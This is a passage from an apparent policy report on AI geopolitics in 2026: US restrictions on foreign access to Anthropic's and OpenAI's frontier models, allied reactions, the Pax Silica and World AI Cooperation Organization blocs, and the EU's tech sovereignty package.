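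The news site Semafor reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group of using Amazon's technique. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to press accounts, Amodei argued that the weakness was narrow. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. In July Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's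 own assessment of the risks.

### The limits on GPT-5.6 and the end of both restrictions

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to hold back a model before release. A day later, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Although the company complied, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default".

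The letter to Anthropic was a legal order that restricted access by nationality, whereas OpenAI received a request. The resulting list shut out most Americans as well as most foreigners.

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Export-control directive | Request from the White House |
| Whom it was meant to exclude | All foreign nationals | Everyone outside an approved group |
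| Start | 12 June | 26 June |
| First easing | 26 June, Mythos 5 only, for named organisations | More companies planned for the following week |
| End | Controls lifted 30 June, access back 1 July | Public launch set for 9 July |

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's first concession let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. These partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners. A Canadian working for an approved American company could therefore use Mythos before the Canadian government had any assurance of getting it back.

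Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The company had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless coding requests.

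OpenAI announced its public launch on 7 July, after more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official replied that companies needed no such permission and that the June executive order barred mandatory licensing. That is formally correct, but ten days later Kessler's testimony was on record, so companies knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" for those that did not follow the voluntary route.

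### Who blamed Washington and who blamed dependence

The harshest criticism came from politicians who do not run governments. On 15 June Renew Europe (2026), the liberal group in the European Parliament, published statements by two of its members. Bart Groothuis of the Netherlands called the order irresponsible and said Europe must build its own models "or face digital colonization". Christophe Grudler of France said the United States held a kill switch over essential technology and was more than willing to use it.

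The European Commission also criticised the order, but more politely. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 14 June that such measures should not discriminate against partners. A few days later, *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quoted him as saying, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe." The order came while Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica.

President Macron criticised the order more strongly than any other head of government. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, he called it a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He also thought it was good that American officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous. He warned that nobody would buy models that the seller could switch off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

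Others warned about dependence without criticising Washington. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Ireland on 14 June that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", and that the mistake would be to accept it and fail to diversify, as Fortune (2026) reported. Carney, a former central banker, compared the reliance on a few models to the 2008 financial crisis. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe and the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau both said that others can cut off a country that relies on their technology.

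British politicians mostly criticised their own country. The Labour MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, wrote on 13 June that hospitals had been piloting the model, and treated its loss as part of a longer national decline. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed British regulation for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the central question for national security was "our AI capability".

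Several leaders asked for access. At Evian on 17 June, Narendra Modi said that all democratic countries should have such models to protect their critical infrastructure (Indian Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called sharing a "mutual interest". Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption.

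The positions of Japan and the Gulf states are less clear. The Associated Press report from Evian quotes no Japanese official, though the head of the Tokyo company Sakana AI was at the lunch. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, covered the European lobbying at length without quoting a Gulf leader. The lack of quotes could mean that these governments are content with American leadership, or that they don't want to annoy a government that licenses their chips.

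Few of these people asked for a world with more AI powers. Most wanted American models on terms they could rely on, and a domestic alternative in case those terms failed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, came closest to calling for a third AI power when he told leaders at the summit that the G7 should produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the first, which would put an allied lab in China's place. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes Indian proposals for a national fund of 500 billion rupees a year and calls to adopt open-source and Chinese models. France took a more concrete step and said it would replace the American data firm Palantir with a domestic supplier, citing the Anthropic case.

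### Does the episode show that allies cannot rely on American AI?

Being a US ally did not guarantee access. Britain is the clearest example. It belongs to the closest American intelligence alliance, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Britain lost access to the model and failed to win an exemption.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that Washington was not deliberately using a kill switch on Europe or its other allies. Several facts support this reading. American customers lost the models too, the government gave a security reason, and the controls lasted 18 days. Foreign customers could still use Opus 4.8, so most of them only had to use a slightly older model instead of the best one during that time.

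The security reason does not explain why the order covered all foreigners. If officials feared that anyone might misuse Fable, they could have asked for a smaller launch for everybody, as they did with GPT-5.6 two weeks later. If they feared Chinese or Russian intelligence, they could have written a rule about China and Russia. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Haste may explain the drafting better than hostility does, but a foreign ministry planning its cyber defences has to allow for both.

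The order's short duration shows that the government did not want to keep allies off Fable permanently, and that the cost to American companies mattered. It is weaker evidence that allies will be safe in the future. A bank that had moved its security monitoring to Mythos would have lost that monitoring for at least 18 days, and attackers need much less time than that. Lutnick's letter also left the government with the power to impose such an order again.

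### Foreign access since July

Washington had removed both restrictions by late October, when Carnegie published its four scenarios, but Winter-Levy and his colleagues saw the June events as the start of a lasting regime. If AI progress accelerates, they expect national security agencies to push for tighter limits on models with stronger cyber and military abilities. Allied government agencies might then get access while the public gets none. At Evian, G7 leaders discussed a similar circle of "trusted partners" that could consist of countries or companies, in talks that diplomats described as delicate.

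The companies can also restrict access themselves. Two months before the government's order, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in the US and abroad. In June, Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to be widely available and OpenAI wanted the same for GPT-5.6, though OpenAI said it was pairing its model's greater capabilities with stronger safeguards and a phased release.

If a lab kept its strongest model to itself, American and foreign customers would be shut out equally, with no need for a nationality order, but governments would still have unequal access. Under commitments Anthropic made in June, American agencies get expanded early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with company engineers to help test it. The commitments promise other governments nothing comparable. An ally could then learn how far the frontier had advanced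 only from Washington or the company, and it would have no product to buy to close the gap.

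## Two blocs: Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Fable and Mythos, including citizens of six countries that had signed an American declaration on AI supply chains six months earlier. That declaration founded Pax Silica, Washington's third attempt within a year to set terms for its partners. In July 2026 China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Kazakhstan joined both groups.

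### From chip quotas to export packages

In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and ten EU members, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, could buy practically none. Every other country got a quota of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, which it could double by signing a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the quota, and data-centre operators that passed a security review could buy much more.

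The rule also limited where companies could build. A cloud company from an allied country could win general permission to build abroad, but it had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. An American company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The rule put American AI hegemony into published terms, so foreign ministries could look up which tier their countries were in.

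Many governments disliked the tier the rule put them in. Poland, Portugal and Greece belong to both the EU and NATO, but they fell into the quota tier along with Israel, Singapore, India and the Gulf states. The European Commission objected that the rule split the EU's members into two classes. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule, partly because the rule had downgraded dozens of friendly countries.

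The withdrawal freed the middle tier from its quotas but left in place controls from October 2023, which require a licence to send advanced chips to listed countries, including China, the Gulf states and those of Central Asia. The eighteen allies and countries such as Poland needed no such licence. Washington no longer had one published scheme for the whole world, and the governments that still needed licences had to negotiate for them.

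In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" AI exports. Under this programme, groups of American companies propose packages that combine chips, data-centre equipment and cloud services with models, security tools and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The government picks some packages and helps with diplomacy and finance. The White House reasoned that countries unable to buy American AI would buy from China.

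A package of this kind is convenient for a country with few engineers, but it makes every layer of the AI stack depend on the same government, and switching suppliers later means replacing several layers at once. The package may not include the best models either. According to Senator Coons's office (2025), a bipartisan Senate resolution urged the government to export chips, cloud infrastructure and models to allies while restricting access to the most advanced technologies. It also insisted that American companies build the most powerful supercomputers and the next generation of models in the United States.

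### What Pax Silica's signatories promise

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed Pax Silica and launched it at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The signatories of the roughly 500-word *Pax Silica Declaration* share a vision of partnership at every layer of the AI supply chain, from software and frontier models to mineral refining and energy. They intend to coordinate against overcapacity and dumping, screen investments more carefully, build trusted cables and data centres, and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. The text does not name China, but overcapacity and dumping are standard Western complaints about Chinese industry.

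The declaration is not legally binding. Its signatories "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend", but they accept no deadlines. The declaration creates no secretariat, budget, voting procedure or penalty.

In the declaration's most valuable passage for a middle power, the signatories state that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack". The June order did not breach this commitment, because a government can endeavour to provide access and still cut it off. The declaration did not give Britain or Japan a right to advance notice or anyone to appeal to. The State Department, which runs Pax Silica, had no formal vote on the order.

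American officials presented the partnership as open and defensive. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, quoted the State Department calling it "positive-sum" and "not about isolating others". Helberg argued that "dependency is vulnerability", New India Abroad reported. He meant dependence on China, but a French or Canadian official could say the same of dependence on American models.

An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers described Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip industry, while the State Department maintained that the project was mainly about AI. The membership would suit such a club, since South Korea, with its memory makers, signed at the start and the Netherlands, with ASML, signed in June 2026. But Washington was not enforcing much of a blockade itself. In the week of the launch, it agreed to let Nvidia sell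 its advanced H200 chips to China. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* criticised that decision as inconsistent with the stakes described at the summit.

### Who joined, and when

Published lists of Pax Silica's members disagree, mostly because they don't distinguish between attending a summit, signing a separate agreement and signing the declaration. Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom* lists the Netherlands and the UAE among the governments that announced the declaration in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American technology-policy institute ITIF, lists only seven signatories that month: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

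Greece signed two similar documents with Helberg, so the date it joined Pax Silica is easy to get wrong. *The United States and Greece Sign Economic Security Declaration* (maritimes.gr, 2025) describes the first, a bilateral declaration signed in Athens on 7 November 2025, before Pax Silica existed. The Greek newspaper Naftemporiki reported that Greece's ambassador signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the State Department on Tuesday, 23 June 2026, two days before the second summit.

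The table compares accession dates with each country's treatment under the diffusion rule. It includes only the most relevant accessions.

| Government | Chips under the January 2025 rule | Signed the Pax Silica Declaration | Signed the San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | No quota | 12 December 2025 | Yes |
| Israel, Singapore | Quota | 12 December 2025 | Yes |
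| Qatar, UAE | Quota | January 2026 | Yes |
| India | Quota | 20 February 2026 | Yes |
| Finland, Sweden | No quota | Before the June 2026 summit | No |
| Greece | Quota | 23 June 2026 | No |
| Germany, Netherlands | No quota | Week of the June 2026 summit | No |
| European Commission, for the EU | Members split | Week of the June 2026 summit | No |
| Argentina, Kazakhstan | Quota | Week of the June 2026 summit | No |
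| Canada | No quota | Not a member | No |

The State Department named ten new countries that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg put the total at 24 on 26 June, in an interview carried by Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). Other totals probably differ because of how they treat the EU and Taiwan. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, while ITIF counted 25 signatories in August. Lithuania was still planning to join in September, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

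Canada's absence from Pax Silica is the oddest, since it had unrestricted access to chips under Biden's chip export rule, attended the first summit as a guest, and is home to the model developer Cohere. Bean, a fellow at ORF America, lists criticisms that the initiative excludes Canada and Mexico, is non-binding, lacks focus and centres on the United States.

The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's accession on 25 June, while the nationality order against Mythos was still in force. The EU wanted secure chip supplies badly enough to sign even though the US was denying Europeans access to the model.

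### From 35 signatures to ten

At the June summit, governments could also sign a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which American officials called the Declaration on AI Opportunity. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) that 35 countries and regions signed the statement, more than had signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

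The statement is mostly about regulation. Its signatories support policies that promote innovation and investment, and want a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy AI. They also plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, easier cross-border venture capital and wider access to computing power. They will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", so a partner could become a supplier as well as a customer. The statement covers both open and closed models.

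Helberg summed up its message by telling the summit that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). Thirteen days earlier, his own government had imposed the strictest restriction on AI models so far. He was objecting to foreign regulation of American companies. Countries that signed loosely agreed to regulate those companies lightly, but Washington made no matching promise about its export controls.

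The next text had far fewer signatories. On 15 November 2026, at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists its five working groups:

- innovation policy
- advanced AI adoption
- supply-chain cooperation
- secure industrial hubs
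- technology security and resilience

The San Francisco Declaration mainly aims to stop unauthorised transfers and misuse of technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). It imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

The ten were the seven original signatories and the first three governments to join them, Qatar, the UAE and India. Five of the nine foreign governments in this smaller group had been subject to chip quotas under the diffusion rule. Germany and the Netherlands, which had faced no quotas, stayed outside the group. Money, minerals, location and an early signature may now count for more in Washington than an old alliance. It is also possible that European governments joined too late to be "founders" and will sign later.

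China's response was hostile. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the ten an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the supply chain in the name of security. The working groups have not yet blockaded anything, and whether they do depends mostly on the last group, which covers technology security.

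Pax Silica has produced less than its summits suggest. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. Pax Pass, a system for verifying cargo shipments, will start in Panama with up to $50 million of American money. The department accepted applications from 12 to 20 August, and by mid-November Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed a recipient. The third project, Foundry School, is developing a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University.

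A planned industrial hub in the Philippines would be about the size of 3,000 football fields. According to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026), tens of thousands of people were protesting against it as the ten governments signed the pact in San Francisco. Bean, who supports Pax Silica, wrote that it had produced few tangible results so far and that some partners would turn to less secure AI unless they saw clear benefits.

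### China's organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. Beijing presented it as a response to developing countries that wanted to close the digital divide, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

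On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its seat in Shanghai. Its task is to promote international cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

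WAICO has more legal weight than Pax Silica because its members have agreed to create an international organisation, while Pax Silica's members have only declared intentions. Such an agreement normally takes effect once enough signatories have ratified it. WAICO members get a seat in a forum but no particular claim on chips or models. The ministry's announcement mentions no shared fund, computing centre or voting rules, and no duty to buy Chinese products or refuse American ones.

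The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Kazakhstan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos sent ministers to sign. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam added their signatures on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Vietnam is the most useful of these to an AI supply chain because it has chip-assembly plants.

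The United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain did not join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese ministry did not name India among the founders, although India belongs to the BRICS group of emerging economies with China, Russia and Brazil, and Beijing would have had good reason to publicize its signature. WAICO therefore has many members but few of the countries that design, make or finance advanced chips. China is its only member with leading frontier developers, as the United States is in Pax Silica, so neither bloc is multipolar internally.

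### Beijing's case against an AI monopoly

China's economic argument, as Science and Technology Daily puts it, is that AI depends on open-source work, a hardware industry spread over many countries, and varied markets, so shutting China out raises everyone's costs and deprives Western companies of customers. Its political argument is that a few countries should not set the rules for a technology that affects all of humanity. At a Beijing press conference in June 2026, an official said that China had "firmly rejected closed and exclusive development models" and technological monopolies, according to China Daily.

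The June order strengthened the political argument by showing how much control one government had over everyone else's access. Chinese labs have also helped other countries by publishing the weights of strong models. But China is one of the two AI powers, and its argument against monopoly would serve a state that wanted half of a duopoly just as well. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told the Associated Press that the two powers' messages differ largely because Beijing has to court third countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has allies.

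A more practical objection is that a country that founds and hosts an organisation can shape its staff, agenda and budget. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded earlier and hosts in Beijing, offers some evidence both for and against this concern. Britain, Germany and France joined it in 2015 against American advice, and it has generally worked like other development banks. But China holds just over a quarter of the votes, enough to block decisions that need a three-quarters majority. In 2023 the bank's Canadian communications director resigned and alleged that Communist Party members dominated it. The bank rejected the allegation, and Canada froze its ties.

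European members gave that bank some protection against Chinese control, because losing them would have hurt its reputation with lenders. WAICO has no such members so far. The presence of Russia, Belarus and Iran, all under Western sanctions, gives European governments another reason to stay away. Governments that want a global forum can instead use the AI panel and annual dialogue that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. But critics of China who refuse to help balance WAICO can hardly complain that it is one-sided.

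### Kazakhstan signs both

Kazakhstan, a country of 21 million people that borders both Russia and China, has cheap electricity and large deposits of critical minerals. In June 2026 its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, with Kazakhstan as a founding member. "We don't want this binary choice," Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press, explaining the reasoning for joining both.

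According to the agency report *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (ABC News, 2026), Pax Silica promises technology partnerships, manufacturing jobs and a place in the supply chain, while WAICO offers a voice in setting AI standards. The two memberships do not conflict on paper, since the Pax Silica Declaration has no exclusivity clause. Its call for "reducing excessive dependencies" could even be used to argue for belonging to both.

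Kazakhstan strikes the same balance, though in different sectors. ABC News reported that a "data center valley" agreed in 2026, with Nvidia among the companies involved, could bring in as much as $10 billion. Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025. The two figures are hard to compare, since the first is the maximum for one project over several years and the second is a single year's investment across the whole economy. But they suggest that Kazakhstan looks to America for AI hardware and to China for much of the rest of its development.

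Washington then added a condition that is not in the declaration. In October 2026 the State Department told the Associated Press that countries cannot be trusted partners "while substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence" ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The statement did not name WAICO but almost certainly meant it. The condition is hard to reconcile with the department's earlier assurance that Pax Silica was not about isolating anyone.

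The seriousness of the warning depends on what "substantively" means. If it covers only adopting Chinese standards or building on Chinese infrastructure, Kazakhstan can keep both memberships by doing little in WAICO beyond attending meetings. If membership itself counts, Kazakhstan has to choose. The valley gives Washington more leverage, because American rules dating from 2023 require a licence to export Nvidia's best chips to Kazakhstan. If Washington refused a licence, Kazakhstan would be left with a half-built data centre, whereas if it left WAICO, it would at first lose only its seat.

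But China is Kazakhstan's neighbour and a major investor there, so it can retaliate outside AI. Xi and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev met in July to expand cooperation. Masalimova called her country's position "very precarious". Kazakhstan faces possible penalties from both sides, which weakens its bargaining position with each. Its best protection is that neither power wants to push it towards the other. Chan says the competition gives power to "swing countries" like Kazakhstan.

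Its absence from the San Francisco Declaration is weak evidence of a first penalty, since Germany and Greece were absent too. A delayed chip licence or exclusion from a Pax Silica project would be better evidence that Washington meant what it said.

### Indonesia and Brazil sign in Shanghai

Indonesia made a more limited commitment. Its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, signed the WAICO agreement, but Indonesia had not joined Pax Silica when Bean wrote after the June summit. American officials were still interested in it, and Bean reports that plans for the cargo-verification system include Indonesia in the second phase. Indonesia has nickel that battery makers need, and Chinese companies control most of the refining. Its cloud services lean toward the United States, with Microsoft promising $1.7 billion of investment in 2024.

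Brazil is also a WAICO founder, whereas neighbouring Argentina joined Pax Silica. As host of the 2025 BRICS summit, Brazil had already backed a joint call for AI governance led by the United Nations. That summer Trump imposed 50% tariffs on many Brazilian goods, partly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. The tariffs gave the Brazilian government less reason to expect rewards for siding with Washington on AI.

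The State Department's warning has less force against Indonesia, which never asked to be a trusted partner and so has no special status to lose. Indonesia can still buy American cloud services and chips on ordinary commercial terms. It does give up a place in Pax Silica's projects, but these have delivered little so far. Kazakhstan signed up for those projects, so Washington can threaten to expel it.

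## The European Union: its own capacity and the American bloc

The European Union can bargain with Washington from a much stronger position than Kazakhstan, but its goals of building its own technological capacity and joining the American bloc are hard to combine. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. On the same day the ambassadors of the 27 member states approved EU membership of Pax Silica without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The Commission signed on 23 June, eleven days after the US government had cut Europeans off from Fable and Mythos.

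Blancato writes in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, that Europe imports more than 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States. Von der Leyen said in the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) that Europe could not risk depending on others for the technologies that keep its hospitals and power grids running. The package has two bills, the Cloud and AI Development Act and Chips Act 2.0, and two strategies, one for open-source software and one for AI in the energy system.

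### Four levels of cloud sovereignty

The cloud bill would set four levels of protection for public-sector data. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes what each level requires, and Blancato works out which levels American companies could meet.

| Level | Main requirement | Could a big American cloud company qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in Europe | Yes |
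| 2 | Audits and safeguards against foreign control | Possibly, through a venture with a European majority owner |
| 3 | No foreign control, and EU personnel | Only if the Commission makes an exception |
| 4 | Full European development and control | No |

If a national tax office wanted to move its records to a cloud, its government would decide how sensitive the records are, pick the matching level and check which providers meet it. If an audit later found the provider in breach, the office would have to switch to another. RUSI points out that many member states would first have to build the capacity for these audits.

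At Level 1 the data stays in Europe, but the US CLOUD Act still applies if the provider is American. At Level 2 a European company separates the data from the American firm that supplies the technology. Only Level 4 excludes American firms, and Blancato places about 1% of public-sector data at that level, mostly from defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

Even a Level 4 cloud would not have kept Claude running for a European hospital in June, but it would protect a hospital that ran an open-weight model on it. The cloud bill therefore deals with one layer of the AI stack and helps with closed models only indirectly.

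National governments would enforce the rules, and Blancato expects American companies to look for contracts in the more lenient countries. RUSI also sees pressure toward stricter choices, since few ministers would want to explain why they had put a national-security system below the highest level. Defence ministries could choose European clouds while ordinary offices stay with Microsoft. An earlier EU attempt to certify cloud security stalled when member states disagreed about sovereignty requirements.

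To avoid American retaliation, the Commission left out a "Buy European" rule that would have required public bodies to prefer European suppliers. France favours such a preference, while Germany wants a more inclusive approach. The Commission could designate foreign countries whose providers may qualify at Level 3. Washington will probably ask for that status, and if the EU refused, it would be publicly declaring that it does not trust an ally's cloud companies.

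### What the EU has money for

The Commission wants to triple Europe's data-centre capacity, now about 12 gigawatts, within five to seven years according to RUSI, or by 2035 according to Blancato. Governments would mark out "acceleration zones" where permits take no more than 12 months. Faster permitting is a sensible priority, since delay costs a data centre more than expensive electricity does. But American companies already spend hundreds of billions on data centres in Europe and elsewhere, so without a European preference they may be the main beneficiaries, and Europe could end up more dependent on them despite tripling its capacity.

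Chips Act 2.0 would replace a 2023 law that subsidised chip factories but produced little. Blancato attributes this to too few customers in Europe wanting the chips. The new bill concentrates on demand. It would connect chip makers with buyers in industries such as cars, cloud computing and defence, and support a European factory for AI chips at 3 nanometres or below, the most advanced class of manufacturing. It would also set up a system to share information when supplies run short. Blancato expects only a modest gain in manufacturing, because Europe's share of world production has stayed at 8–10% since the 1990s. European designers of specialised AI chips will benefit more, Blancato thinks.

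The Open Source Strategy encourages public bodies to become early customers for software whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. It does not require them to buy such software, and is softer than earlier drafts.

Most of the large figures attached to these plans are estimates of what companies and governments together might spend:

| Purpose | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Tripling data-centre capacity | €200 billion (RUSI) or €300 billion (Blancato) | Estimate, mostly private money according to RUSI |
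| Capacity in leading-edge AI chips | €120 billion | Estimate, public and private together |
| Open-source software | €2 billion over seven years | Estimate, to draw in public and private money |
| American AI chips | At least $40 billion | Purchase planned under the EU–US trade agreement |

SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026), from the chip industry's trade association, reports that in June the member states had only a partial negotiating position on the European Competitiveness Fund. The fund is part of the next long-term EU budget, which begins in 2028. Until then the Commission has to rely on existing programmes, national treasuries and investors.

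The European Parliament and the Council, where member governments vote, must still approve both bills and can amend them. The first Chips Act took about 19 months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, its successor would take effect in early 2028.

### The quarrel over Pax Silica

Joining Pax Silica was much less expensive but caused a sharper dispute. On 27 March the ambassadors did not authorise the Commission to open talks with Washington. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reported that one country, France, would have voted against. According to Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026), the French delegation disputed that it was alone and said seven other governments were also asking for clarification and objecting to the American refusal to negotiate.

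France saw Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to the Euronews report *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (Bertuzzi, 2026). France and several other governments wanted to know who would run the alliance, how it would relate to the G7 and whether it would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment.

The Commission answered most of these questions in writing. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* describes a statement to the Council in which the Commission said that the non-binding declaration would not affect European export controls, investment screening or regulation. The Commission also promised to report to the member states regularly and seek their guidance before meetings, because some of them feared that Washington would try to divide them. Finland and Sweden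 had already joined on their own, and the Commission argued that the EU would do better as a bloc.

The Commission's main reason was chips. On the day of the summit its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who eleven days earlier had criticised the order against Anthropic, said that the EU had to secure its semiconductor supply, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). In its statement, the Commission assumed that the EU–US trade declaration of August 2025 already guaranteed European access to advanced chips, and it planned to ask Washington to confirm this. The assumption was optimistic, because the United States promised in the declaration only to try to ease chip exports once Europe had security rules like its own. The promise also concerned chips, whereas the June order had cut off access to models.

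The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* sets out the choice as Brussels may have seen it. Because Europe does not make enough advanced chips, it can either help shape the rules from inside the pact or have others shape them. Critics reply that signing ties Europe to an AI stack that Washington defines. The Fudan University scholar Ding Chun makes the critics' case in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He warns that the US could force Europe to buy more American technology, but he also describes the declaration as a geopolitical expression that nobody can enforce. If so, the pressure he fears would have to come from Europe's existing dependence on American chips and clouds, and Europe would face that pressure whether or not it signed.

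Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly supported joining and wanted the EU to present a united front to Washington. Six days before the Commission signed, Germany and France published the *Franco-German Joint paper on Digital Sovereignty* (BMDS, 2026), in which they plan a shared catalogue of sovereign digital products and a common way of assessing Europe's critical dependencies. The paper leaves out defence and national security, which EU treaties reserve to the member states. Berlin and Paris have made no such commitment to each other in those fields, where losing a model like Mythos would matter most.

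The Dutch, with ASML, had the most to offer. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026) gives economic reasons for signing, including jobs, investment and the country's leading role in the chip industry. According to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, The Hague wanted to join early but waited for the rest of the EU. On the same trip to Washington, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, resisted American pressure for tighter limits on chip-equipment sales to China, saying it was undesirable "if cooperation becomes cooperation by force". The Dutch evidently did not see signing as a promise to follow American export policy.

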